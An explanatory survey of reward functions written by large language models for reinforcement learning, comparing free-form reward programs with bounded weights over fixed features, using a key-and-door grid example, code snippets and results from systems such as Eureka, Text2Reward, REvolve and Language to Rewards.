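# Reward functions written by language models: how much freedom to give the model, and how to check the result

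## What a reward function does, and the ways a language model can supply one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the program that controls a robot or a character in a game, learns by trial and error which actions to take. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts a learning algorithm shifts its behaviour towards actions that have led to more reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. People have traditionally written reward functions by hand, but since about 2023 researchers have also had large language models write them from a description of the task in ordinary language.

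People find reward functions hard to design, which makes it tempting to give the work to a language model. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners in which 92% reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% considered their final rewards sub-optimal.

In *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues (2025) sort the uses of language models in reinforcement learning by whether the model acts as the agent, plans subgoals for it or supplies its reward. They divide the last group into models that write reward code and models that score the agent's behaviour themselves. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLREF* that scoring every time step with a language model takes too much computation. Reward code needs the language model only while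 it is being written. After that it is an ordinary program, which a person can read before training starts.

### States, policies and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, which contains everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the reward function gives a number that depends on the state, the action, and sometimes the new state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives each state either one action or a probability for each action. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to a state where the interaction ends.

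What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards counting for less. In the notation of Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the return from step t onwards is

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. With γ = 1 a reward has the same value however late it comes, so an agent that can always reach its goal eventually has no reason to hurry. Values a little below 1 make the agent prefer the quicker route without making it blind to distant rewards.

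An optimal policy earns the highest expected return, which is an average because the environment, the policy or both may involve chance. More than one policy can be optimal. The environment, the discount factor and the reward function determine which policies are optimal, and of these only the reward function carries information about what people want the agent to do.

### A key, a door and a goal

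In a simplified version of DoorKey, a standard test environment, a wall with a locked door divides a small grid into two rooms. The agent has to pick up the key in the first room, open the door and walk to the goal, a square in the second room. Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page lists seven actions, five of which are useful here: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, and toggle, which opens the door.

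The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step. The discount factor is 0.99; *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same value for its DoorKey agents. The shortest solution takes 20 steps. Its reward comes 19 steps after the first, so its discounted return is 0.99^19, or about 0.83. An agent that takes 30 steps gets 0.99^29, or about 0.75, and one that never reaches the goal gets 0. The optimal policies are therefore the ones that finish in 20 steps.

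The official environment instead gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit) for success, and it also ends an episode when the agent reaches the step limit. The version here uses a flat reward of 1 and no step limit to keep the arithmetic simple. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) also uses a flat reward of 1.

A reward like this one, zero almost everywhere, is called sparse. Sparse rewards are easy to write, because the writer only has to specify the outcome and not how to reach it, but they are hard to learn from. An untrained agent acts more or less at random. With five useful actions, its chance of producing one particular sequence of 20 is 1 in 5^20, or about 1 in 95 trillion. Its chance of reaching the goal is far higher, because many longer routes also lead there, but Wang and colleagues warn that random exploration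 in this kind of task may still not reach the final reward within any practical amount of training.

Until the agent reaches the goal, every episode returns 0. An episode in which it picked up the key and opened the door scores the same as one in which it spun on the spot, so the learning algorithm can't reinforce one over the other. The first success only partly solves this problem, because a single 1 after 200 actions doesn't show which of them led to it.

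A dense reward gives the agent points at many steps. The agent might get some for picking up the key, some for opening the door, and perhaps a few for each square it moves closer to the goal. It then gets feedback within its first few episodes. But somebody has to decide what counts as progress and how many points each part is worth, and those decisions can be wrong.

One way a reward function can go wrong is reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. A well-known case comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* explains that the game's score depends on hitting targets along the route, not on progress round the course. The researchers had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, but their agent drove in circles, hitting the same few targets again and again. DeepMind (2020) notes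 that circling was the optimal policy under that reward, so the learning algorithm had worked correctly.

### What a written reward is for

Reward code from a language model can play three roles, and the code may look much the same in all of them.

Sometimes a reward function written by a language model defines the task, because no task reward exists yet. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used a model to write rewards for movements such as a simulated robot's front flip, for which it had no expert-written reward. The generated code was the only numerical statement of what the robot should do, and people judged the result from video.

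When a task reward already exists, the written code can supply a shaping term, an extra reward that speeds up learning. The agent trains on the sum r′ = r + F, where r is the task reward and F is the shaping term. In the key-and-door task, r remains 1 at the goal, and F might add a bonus for picking up the key. The bonus is meant to help the agent find the goal without changing what counts as success.

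The remaining role is reward replacement. The agent trains on the written reward alone, and a separate fitness measure, often the task reward itself, grades the finished policy. Ma and colleagues work this way, on the grounds that the true reward may be too hard to learn from directly. They and Liu and colleagues both state the aim as a reward design problem, which is a search through a space of candidate reward functions for

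R* = the reward function R for which fitness(π_R) is highest

where π_R is the policy that results from training on R. A candidate's own reward values play no part in the comparison. This is sensible, since a reward function that pays 100 for everything would otherwise win.

In the interface that Wang and colleagues give their language model, the function receives the task reward as one of its inputs and returns the reward on which the agent will train. If the function starts from the task reward and adds bonuses to it, the bonuses are a shaping term. If it starts from zero, it replaces the task reward. The two versions can differ by a single line of code. If the language model leaves out a reward for reaching the goal, the omission does no harm in a shaping term, because the agent still receives the task reward of 1, but it ruins a replacement, because the agent then gets nothing for reaching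 the goal.

### What the language model hands back

Formats for written rewards differ in how much they leave to the language model. In a free-form reward program the model decides everything: which quantities to look at, how to combine them, and all the numbers. Eureka and Text2Reward both use this format. For DoorKey, Wang and colleagues print a program that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote at its first attempt. Stripped down and adapted to the key-and-door task, it amounts to this:

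```python
def reward_fn(task_reward, event, memory):
    total = task_reward
    if event == "key picked up" and not memory["key"]:
        total += 0.20            # once per episode
        memory["key"] = True
    if event == "door opened" and not memory["door"]:
        total += 0.25            # once per episode
        memory["door"] = True
    if memory["key"]:
        total += 0.01            # every step with the key in hand
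    return total, memory
```

The `memory` lasts for one episode and makes one-time bonuses possible. The original program also subtracts 0.02 per step once the agent has used 80% of its allowed steps. Since the total starts from the task reward, everything the program adds or subtracts is a shaping term.

With named reward modules the model still writes code, but in separate pieces, and the reward is their weighted sum. Each module in MLREF has a specification, consisting of a name, the names and types of its inputs, and a description of its purpose. The language model writes the specifications first and the code for them afterwards. The reward for taking action a in state s is

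R(s, a) = w_1·m_1(s, a) + w_2·m_2(s, a) + … + w_K·m_K(s, a)

where m_k is the output of module number k and w_k is its weight. For the key-and-door task a model might return four modules, each with a short function behind it:

| Module | Inputs | Purpose | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| `key_pickup` | key in hand, now and one step ago | 1 on the step that picks up the key | 0.20 |
| `door_opening` | door state, now and one step ago | 1 on the step that opens the door | 0.25 |
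| `approach` | positions of the agent and its next target | 1 for each square nearer to the target | 0.02 |
| `goal` | position of the agent | 1 on reaching the goal | 1.00 |

The `goal` module is required because the agents in MLREF train only on the weighted sum. The language model doesn't have to set all the weights. A person or a separate procedure can set them without changing the modules.

The language model has the least to do when it only sets weights for fixed features. People choose the features, write the code that measures them and decide how the measurements turn into reward. The model then supplies one number per feature, within a stated range. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues, 2026) uses five features to train teams of simulated agents, with each weight between 0 and 5. The language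 model receives an instruction in plain words, such as "avoid collisions", and returns five named weights.

The same arrangement would suit the key-and-door task. Its five features, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1, could be closeness to the key, having the key, closeness to the door, the door being open, and closeness to the goal. With the same range of 0 to 5, the language model's entire answer might be:

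```json
{"near_key": 1.0, "has_key": 2.0, "near_door": 1.0,
 "door_open": 3.0, "near_goal": 2.0}
```

These numbers don't determine whether the agent receives the weighted sum at every step or only the change in that sum from one step to the next. People wrote the surrounding code that determines this. Keddouri and colleagues give the agent a discounted version of the change, in addition to the task reward.

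### What to ask of a format

The first consideration in choosing between these formats is whether they can express what people want from the agent. Suppose the owner of the grid decides that the agent should also shut the door behind it. This can be added as a line in a free-form program or as another module in a set of modules. No setting of the five weights can express it, so a person would have to write a sixth feature.

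Someone checking the result can read five named weights in a few seconds, but a long program can take an afternoon. Reading the reward is only part of checking it. To judge whether 3.0 is too much for an open door, the checker also needs to know what the code around the weights does and what else the agent could be doing, and the language model's answer includes neither.

A small change to a number in the written reward can change which behaviour is best. Under the free-form program, an agent that has the key and stands one step from the goal gets 1.01 for finishing, which is 1 from the task and 0.01 for the key. If it stands still for ever, it collects 0.01 per step, which at γ = 0.99 is worth 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1.00, so finishing is better by only 0.01. If the language model had written 0.02 instead, finishing would be worth 1.02 and standing still 2.00, and the optimal policy would never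 reach the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping terms of a particular form cannot change the optimal policy, but a flat bonus for holding the key does not have that form.

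## Letting the model write the whole reward program

Text2Reward and Eureka, both from 2023, used GPT-4 to write free-form reward programs, and most later systems have kept their basic loop. The language model writes a reward program, a learning algorithm trains an agent on it, and the model uses a report on the outcome to write the next version.

### The loop, step by step

To write a reward program, the language model needs information about which quantities the program can measure. Text2Reward, by Xie and colleagues, describes the environment as a set of Python classes that list the robot, the objects and the quantities belonging to each. The prompt also contains the instruction in ordinary language and library functions that might help, such as one for calculating the distance between points. In some experiments, it includes a finished reward function from a similar task. Eureka, by Ma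 and colleagues, replaces the hand-written description of the environment with parts of the simulator's source code. A script extracts the code that defines the state and the actions, and the model receives it together with a description of the task.

The model returns a Python function, which may crash. Text2Reward runs the function and sends any error message back to the model until the code works. Xie and colleagues report that this lowers the share of faulty programs from 10% to almost zero. Eureka instead asks for 16 programs at once, so that at least one is likely to run. On every task, at least one of the first 16 did.

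A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a new policy on each working program. Eureka grades each policy with the fitness measure, such as the forward speed of a running robot, and keeps the program that produced the best policy. Text2Reward instead trains on one program at a time, and a person decides whether the result is good enough.

In Text2Reward, a person watches videos of the trained agent and comments in plain words, without seeing any code. When a simulated four-legged robot was told to lie down and did so upside down, one comment about its torso was enough for the model to correct this in the next program. Eureka automates this feedback with what Ma and colleagues call reward reflection, a log of how each part of the reward and the fitness measure changed during training. If one part hardly changed, the model can infer that the agent wasn't learning from it, and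 can rescale or replace it. The model then writes 16 variants of the best program so far. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 programs, for a total of 400 programs.

One published program, for turning an object in a robot hand, shows the kind of mistake that this process can repair. The first version added the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, so it rewarded the hand for staying away. A revised version replaced the distance with an exponential that is highest when the fingers touch the object.

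### The results of 2023, and how they have held up

Xie and colleagues tested Text2Reward on 17 manipulation tasks, in which a simulated robot moves objects such as cubes, drawers and chairs. On 13 of them, the generated rewards matched or beat rewards that experts had written and tuned. For the six movements without an expert-written reward, such as the front flip, the generated rewards led to success rates between 94% and 100%, as judged by the researchers. Comments from people helped most on a cube-stacking task, raising success from zero to nearly 100% within two rounds, but helped less when the first program was poor.

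Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with 10 kinds of robot. They compared its rewards with those written by the tasks' designers, with the bare fitness measure used as a reward, and with Language to Rewards (L2R), an earlier system in which the language model only sets parameters for reward terms that people have written. They report that Eureka beat the human rewards on 83% of the tasks, by 52% on average. In their more detailed account, Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all 9 tasks in one collection and 15 of 20 in the other. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the headline figure seems to count ties as wins. The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which if anything disadvantaged Eureka.

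L2R did worse than Eureka on the harder tasks even when Eureka had completed only its first round and both had produced the same number of rewards. Ma and colleagues attribute this to L2R's lack of expressivity. Eureka's later rounds also helped, as two rounds of 16 programs gave better results than 32 first attempts. Reducing the reward reflection to the fitness score alone lowered the average score on the first collection by 28.6%.

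Starting Eureka's search from a human-written reward gave better results than either the human reward or Eureka alone, even when the human reward was poor. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at knowing which quantities matter but worse at turning them into a reward. If they are right, choosing those quantities is the part of reward design that people can most safely keep.

Later tests show that these results depend on the language model. In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran Eureka on seven robot tasks. They scaled the scores so that training on the bare fitness measure gets 0 and training on the human reward gets 1. Eureka averaged 2.00 with GPT-4o but only 0.63 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. On some two-handed tasks where the human rewards work well, such as stacking blocks, Eureka with GPT-4o-mini had less than half the success rate of the human rewards.

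### What a program can express

A fixed weighted sum can reward only what its features measure. A program can compute new features from anything in the state, apply a rule only under certain conditions, use nonlinear formulas such as the exponential above, and store information from earlier steps.

The five weights cannot get the agent to shut the door behind it, because `door_open` has the same weight in both rooms. The owner of the grid wants the door open while the agent is on its way through and shut by the time it finishes. A program can express this with a condition, and it can also pay for the key exactly once:

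```python
def reward_fn(task_reward, state, memory):
    total = task_reward
    if state.has_key and not memory["key_paid"]:
        total += 0.20              # first pickup only
        memory["key_paid"] = True
    if task_reward > 0 and state.door_open:
        total -= 0.30              # finished with the door open
    return total, memory
```

Shutting the door takes about five extra steps: two turns to face it, one to close it, and two to turn back. An agent that shuts the door reaches the goal in 25 steps, for a discounted return of 0.99^24, or about 0.79. If it leaves the door open, it finishes in 20 steps but gets only 0.70 × 0.99^19, or about 0.58, so shutting the door is the better policy. A penalty below about 0.05 would not have been enough, because a five-step delay reduces the discounted reward by about 5%.

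The key bonus needs the memory if the agent can put the key down again. The state shows whether the agent has the key now, but not whether it has had the key before, so without the memory the program could only give 0.20 for every pickup. Dropping the key and picking it up again takes two steps, so an agent that did nothing else would collect a discounted total of 0.20 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 10, while reaching the goal gives at most 1.

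A feature can also contain conditions and nonlinear formulas, so a person could write a sixth feature for the door and keep the weighted sum. With a free-form program, nobody has to foresee the need for that feature before the language model starts writing.

The same freedom allows mistakes that are easy to overlook. The revised program for the robot hand also contains a penalty for turning the object too fast. The penalty is 0.2 just above the speed limit of 0.5 but only about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5, so a slight excess is penalized far more than a large one. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) includes a driving reward that subtracts 100 for a collision, but its last step limits the total to between −1 and 1, so the reward for a crash can never fall below −1. A search can keep such lines because it compares trained policies, and a policy may do well despite them.

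### Tasks that no reward on single steps can express

A reward is called Markov if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of trajectories, which are records of the states and actions in an episode. The paper proves that for each definition there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

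One of their examples, which has two states with two actions in each, carries over to the grid. Suppose each room has a pillar that the agent can pass on the left or the right in the same number of steps. The owner doesn't want the agent to pass on the right in both rooms, perhaps because the floor there wears out. The other three combinations are equally good.

A Markov reward would have to make those three combinations optimal and the fourth not. If left-left and left-right are both optimal, then both sides of the second pillar must be worth the same to an agent that reaches it. The reward can't depend on what happened in the first room, so the two sides must also be worth the same to an agent that passed the first pillar on the right. Right-left must be optimal, so right-right would be optimal too.

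A program with memory can handle this case by recording the side on which the agent passed the first pillar and subtracting reward if both passes are on the right. A Markov reward is enough if the owner only requires every acceptable policy to score higher than the unacceptable one. A small penalty for each pass on the right achieves this because right-right incurs it twice, but it also makes left-left the only optimal policy.

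Memory does not help with every such task. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which two policies differ only in what they would do in a state that neither reaches. An owner may prefer one policy, but both lead to the same events and so earn the same return under any reward.

For small, fully described environments, Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that find a suitable Markov reward or show that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions for checking directly whether a reward can produce a given ranking of policies. Few robot tasks come with a list of acceptable policies, so these results are more useful for recognising a specification that no Markov reward can satisfy than for writing a reward.

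Memory also makes learning harder. Abel and colleagues left history-based rewards out of their study partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length. A single flag such as `key_paid` only doubles the number of situations, but the agent should be able to observe the flag. Otherwise, it can't tell why the same pickup sometimes earns 0.20 and sometimes nothing.

### One search is a gamble

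The language model may write a good program on one run and a bad one on the next. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) measured how much this matters in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. Their method, LEARN-Opt, follows Eureka's loop but needs neither source code nor a fitness measure. The language model reads a written description of the system to be controlled and writes its own measures of success, and three separately generated evaluators vote on the best candidate.

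LEARN-Opt and Eureka each ran ten times on five tasks, with 40 candidates per run. Agents were then retrained on the winner of each run, using four random seeds not used in the search. A seed fixes the chance events in training. The table gives the results for three of the tasks, and higher is better throughout.

| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka, average run | Eureka, best run | LEARN-Opt, average run | LEARN-Opt, best run |
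|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Opening a drawer, share of steps with it open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

On all five tasks, the average run did worse than the reward that came with the environment, even though each run had picked the best of 40 candidates. The best of ten runs often did better than that reward. This comparison slightly overstates how well the two systems did, because the best run was chosen by its score on the same test. The language model was gpt-4.1-nano, a small one, so a stronger model might well need fewer attempts.

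Some of the variation comes from choosing badly among the candidates. When Cardenoso and Caarls gave LEARN-Opt the proper fitness measure, the four-legged robot's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 2.50 to 0.41. A reliable measure of success is therefore worth using when one is available, even with a system that doesn't require it.

A model is less likely to write a good reward program without feedback between attempts. Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, sampled 30 independent programs for each of four tasks. On two grid tasks, the resulting agents succeeded 2.1% and 0.8% of the time on average. An evolutionary search with the same number of programs found programs whose agents succeeded 97% and 76% of the time. On all four tasks, the best independent program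 fell far short of the search's result.

Training the agents takes far more computing than querying the language model. Hazra and colleagues needed 16 high-end graphics processors (GPUs) for about 50 hours to train one generation of 16 driving agents. A full search of seven generations took about 5,600 GPU hours, which limited them to two random seeds. Simple environments require much less. Jaswal and colleagues report 1 to 3 GPU hours for a search on a grid task, 6 to 7 hours for a robot task, and between 3 and 11 dollars for the language model.

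### Searching with more care

Eureka builds each round on a single program and discards the rest, including weaker programs that contain one good idea. REvolve, a system by Hazra and colleagues, instead keeps several groups of reward programs and has the language model either change one part of a program or combine the best parts of two. People watch pairs of videos and choose the better driving or walking. The Elo system, used in chess, turns these choices into scores that replace the fitness measure. Hazra and colleagues argue that anyone able to write a good fitness measure for driving could probably have written the reward as well.

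A new group of judges preferred REvolve's agents to Eureka's on all three tasks. For driving, the Elo scores were 1575 for REvolve, 1499 for Eureka, 1397 for an expert-written reward and 1586 for a human driver. On the usual scale, REvolve's 76-point lead over Eureka means winning about 61% of comparisons between them. For a running humanoid, the lead was 29 points, which means winning about 54%. These advantages are modest, and two seeds are weak evidence for them.

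RF-Agent arranges the reward programs in a tree, where each program is a child of the one it modifies. It chooses which program to develop next using Monte Carlo tree search, which balances developing branches that have done well against trying those it has explored little. The language model also estimates how likely each reward is to produce expert behaviour, which helps early on, when nearly every program scores close to zero. To extend the tree, the model can restructure a reward, adjust its numbers, borrow parts from strong programs, reason about the sequence of changes that led to the current reward, or try something deliberately different.

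With 80 programs per search and GPT-4o, Gao and colleagues report average scores of 2.68 for RF-Agent, 2.03 for REvolve and 2.00 for Eureka, on a scale where the human reward scores 1. Much of the height of these averages comes from one task, opening a cabinet. The human reward hardly works on that task, with a success measure of 0.11 against 0.04 for the bare fitness measure, so even moderate success gives a score of 7 or 10. Their listed scores for the other six tasks average about 1.34 for RF-Agent, 1.11 for REvolve and 1.19 for Eureka. RF-Agent still comes first, but its advantage over the human reward is much smaller. With GPT-4o-mini, the averages for these six tasks are about 1.25 for RF-Agent and 0.83 for Eureka, so the better search may help most when the model is weak.

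RF-Agent trains an agent for every program it tries. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CARD, a system designed to avoid some of that training. CARD trains an agent on the first program and stores some of its successful and unsuccessful trajectories. It then applies each revised reward to the stored trajectories and compares the average reward per step. If the successful trajectories don't have a higher average often enough, CARD skips the training and gives the language model feedback on what went wrong.

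CARD made one initial attempt and two revisions per task. On 10 of 12 manipulation tasks, its agents roughly matched or beat agents trained on expert-written rewards. CARD used about 14,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka. A third revision made performance considerably worse on two tasks. The check can only compare behaviour that some agent has already shown, so a reward function may rank all the stored trajectories correctly and still give too much reward for behaviour that none of them contains.

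Sun and colleagues also found that the generated code failed to run 48% of the time for Text2Reward, 17% for Eureka, 12% for CARD and 6% for L2R. Text2Reward's rate is far above the 10% that Xie and colleagues found before repairs, perhaps because the tests used different versions of GPT-4 and different prompts. L2R probably did best because its language model only chooses coefficients, so it writes very little code that could fail.

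### When the agent cannot see enough

All of these systems leave the agent's observations as they are. LIMEN, by Jaswal and colleagues, lets the language model write the code for those too. It evolves pairs of programs, one that turns the simulator's raw state into the agent's observations and one that computes the reward. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes 30 pairs per search. LIMEN keeps good pairs of different sizes and complexity so the search doesn't settle on one design too early.

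They tested it on three grid tasks and two robot tasks. In the medium grid task, the agent has to put one object next to another. In the hard one, it has to complete a sequence of steps across several rooms, much as in the key-and-door task. By default the agent sees only a 7 × 7 patch of the grid around it. When the search could change only the reward, the agents succeeded 19% of the time on the medium task and 1% on the hard one. When it could change both, they succeeded 99% and 85% of the time.

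The grid rewards were sensible. The one for the medium task gave bonuses for each stage and guided the agent from one to the next. But the agent could not easily tell from its observations where the objects were relative to each other, and a better reward doesn't supply that information. Someone whose agent fails under several sensible rewards should check the observations before asking for another reward.

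Letting the model write more does not always help, though. On a task in which a robot arm follows a moving target, changing only the reward led to 70% success, while changing both the reward and the observations led to 45%. Jaswal and colleagues suspect that the model made the observations needlessly complicated. The winning pair had scored 67% during the search but fell to 45% when retrained with ten new seeds and the same amount of training. A search that picks the highest of 30 noisy scores tends to pick a lucky one, so the winner needs to be retrained and scored again with new seeds.

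### Reward programs for mathematical reasoning

The method also works when the agent being trained is a language model. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) used Kimi K2 to write reward programs for training a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The smaller model writes its reasoning and then an answer, and the reward program scores the text.

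Kimi K2 wrote ten reward programs in each of five rounds, and after each round it received a ranking of all the programs so far. Each program was added to three hand-written rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, which were kept throughout. Ahmadi and colleagues scored the trained models by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that falls when the model answers incorrectly or gives no readable answer. The search took about 40 hours on one consumer GPU.

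With the three fixed rewards alone, F1 was 0.609. Adding the 50 programs one at a time gave F1 scores from 0.059 to 0.787. The best combination of five programs reached 0.795 in one run and 0.785 on average over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.013. Five programs drawn at random from the same pool scored 0.047.

The collapse of the random set is weak evidence that the ranked feedback produces the gain, as Ahmadi and colleagues conclude, because they drew only one random set and it happened to include the program that had scored 0.059 on its own. The result does show that one bad reward can ruin a sum of otherwise reasonable ones, even with the correct answer still in the reward. Feedback seems to have helped only a little, since the average F1 of new programs rose from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the last. Combining programs may not have helped at all, because the best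 single program scored 0.787.

The winning programs were also chosen using the same 1,319 test questions that were used for the final scores. This probably inflates their scores slightly, but it is very unlikely to explain a gain of 0.18 over the fixed rewards.

The best single program doesn't check the answer. It counts the lines of reasoning and gives 3 points for three or more, as much as one of the fixed rewards gives for a correct answer. The trained model wrote only about six lines on average despite the apparent incentive to pad, and its correct answers contained more lines and more arithmetic than its wrong ones. The reward did little harm, probably because the training method compares each answer's reward with the average for the four answers the model writes to the same question. Once all four have at least three lines, they all get the same 3 points, so only the fixed rewards determine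 which answer the model learns from.

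## Restricting the model to bounded, named weights over fixed features

Designers can fix the features of the reward function and let the language model set only their weights, instead of having it write a free-form program.

### From features to a checked answer

People first write the code for the features, once for each environment. The key-and-door task needs five short functions, such as one that returns 1 when the agent has the key and 0 when it doesn't.

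Next they put the features on a common scale. If the distance to the key ranged from 0 to 12 squares while `has_key` was 0 or 1, a weight of 1 would have a very different effect on each. They instead use closeness to the key, 1 − distance / 12, which stays between 0 and 1.

They also name each feature, describe it for the language model and set a range for its weight. The range limits the weight's size and can also fix its sign. With a range of 0 to 5, the model can ignore a feature but can't turn a reward into a penalty, so any penalty has to be built into the feature. For example, Keddouri and colleagues use a collision feature that falls when agents crowd together. Their speed feature rises with speed, so if an operator wants slow agents, the model can do no more than set its weight to 0, which removes speed from the reward.

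The language model then reads the descriptions and an instruction, and returns one number per feature. The reward for taking action a in state s is

R(s, a) = Σ w_i·f_i(s, a)

where f_i is the value of feature number i and w_i is its weight. Before the weights reach the training code, a validator checks the answer:

```python
import json

NAMES = {"near_key", "has_key", "near_door", "door_open", "near_goal"}

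def read_weights(answer):
    weights = json.loads(answer)             # fails unless it is valid JSON
    if set(weights) != NAMES:
        raise ValueError("missing or unknown feature")
    for name, w in weights.items():
        if type(w) not in (int, float) or not 0 <= w <= 5:
            raise ValueError("bad weight for " + name)
    return weights
```

The validator rejects any answer that contains a new feature, a formula or a weight of 500, and a rejection only requires querying the model again. But the validator accepts any five numbers in the range, including five zeros, so passing the check does not guarantee that the weights will produce the intended behaviour.

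The answer is short enough for a small model to write. Keddouri and colleagues use Qwen 2.5 3B, which takes about 200 milliseconds per answer and under 2 gigabytes of graphics memory. They argue that turning an instruction into five numbers requires the ability to follow instructions, not open-ended reasoning. Following instructions is enough to produce a valid answer, but language models are often poor at finding the best numbers.

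### Prepared reward terms in Language to Rewards

An early system of this kind was Language to Rewards, the L2R that served as a comparison for Eureka. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, wrote a set of general reward terms for two simulated robots and had GPT-4 fill in their parameters. The reward has the form

R(s, a) = −Σ w_i·n_i(r_i(s, a, ψ_i))

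Each residual r_i measures how far the robot is from a target set by ψ_i. For body height, the residual is the actual height minus ψ_i. The function n_i turns the residual into a number that is 0 at the target and positive elsewhere. The weights w_i can't be negative, so the reward is highest when every residual is 0.

This gives the model more freedom than weights alone. A weight determines how much body height matters, while ψ determines which height is right.

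GPT-4 works in two steps. It first expands the user's request into a fuller description of the movement by filling in a template that people wrote for that type of robot. Then, given a second prompt, it translates the description into code that does little more than pass numbers to prepared functions, which set the weights and targets.

Yu and colleagues use a planner instead of training a policy. The planner simulates possible sequences of actions, starts carrying out the one with the highest reward and plans again at the next step. The user sees the result immediately and can correct it in words. In one demonstration, four instructions were enough to get a four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk.

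They tested L2R on nine tasks for the four-legged robot and eight for a robot arm with a many-jointed hand. GPT-4 produced ten answers for each task, and they ran each answer 50 times. L2R could handle about 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for Code-as-Policies, in which the model writes a plan out of ready-made movements. L2R had a higher success rate on 11 of the 17 tasks and a similar one on the rest. The experiment is good evidence for using rewards instead of ready-made movements, but it doesn't compare prepared terms with free-form rewards. When Ma and colleagues made that comparison, L2R did worse on the harder tasks.

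A prepared term helps only if the model uses it. When Yu and colleagues removed the first step and asked GPT-4 for the reward directly, it often rewarded an open drawer but left out a reward for moving the robot's hand to the handle. A validator that requires a number for every feature would make this omission less likely, because the model would have to give the hand's distance from the handle a weight, even if it was 0.

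The system also pushed and grasped objects with a real robot arm, but only after Yu and colleagues wrote another reward term that favours steady motion, because the planner had found movements in simulation that were too fast for the real hardware. They acknowledge that prepared terms make the system more stable but somewhat less flexible. For example, their terms can't express a reward that changes over time.

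### Systems that ask only for weights

In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 set four reward weights for a racing game. The features cover speed, leaving the road, position across the road and alignment with the track. After each round of training, o3 received all its earlier weights, along with statistics such as the average speed and the success rate, and proposed new ones. Success means completing a lap without leaving the road or running out of time. A human expert did the same job from the same written summaries, and neither saw any video.

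| Round | Success with o3's weights | Success with the expert's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 72.4% | 86.8% |
| 4 | 76.8% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 80.4% | 26.0% |

The model reached a usable result sooner than the expert, though the expert reached a better one. In the last round, the expert only doubled the penalty for leaving the road, from 50 to 100. The success rate fell from 93.6% to 26.0%, and more than half of the attempts ran out of time. Results in that round varied enormously between random seeds, so some of the drop may be bad luck. Even so, a reader comparing the two sets of weights would have had little reason to expect the drop.

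Afonso and colleagues restrict the model less than Keddouri and colleagues do. They ask o3 to return only the weights, with 0 for any that are irrelevant to the user's request, but they let it choose the signs and set no firm limits. One of the four numbers, for position across the road, is more like a target in Language to Rewards than a weight. Setting it to −0.5 teaches the car to drive in the middle of the left lane.

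Keddouri and colleagues measured what happens when the weights change during training. In a task where three agents must each cover a different landmark, the agents succeeded 74.4% of the time without any shaping term. Success fell to 15.2% when the language model set new weights before every episode, but was 86.7% when each update moved the weights only a fifth of the way towards the model's latest proposed weights. The learning algorithm reuses stored experience, and the researchers attribute the drop to 15.2% mainly to stored rewards calculated with outdated weights.

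The researchers ran no comparison with weights that a person had set once and left alone, so the language model's contribution to the gain is unclear. On a second task, in which agents must cooperate to collect food, success rose from 0.1% to 95.9%, but Keddouri and colleagues say that hand-set weights would plausibly have worked there too. Much of the benefit may come from the five features that people designed.

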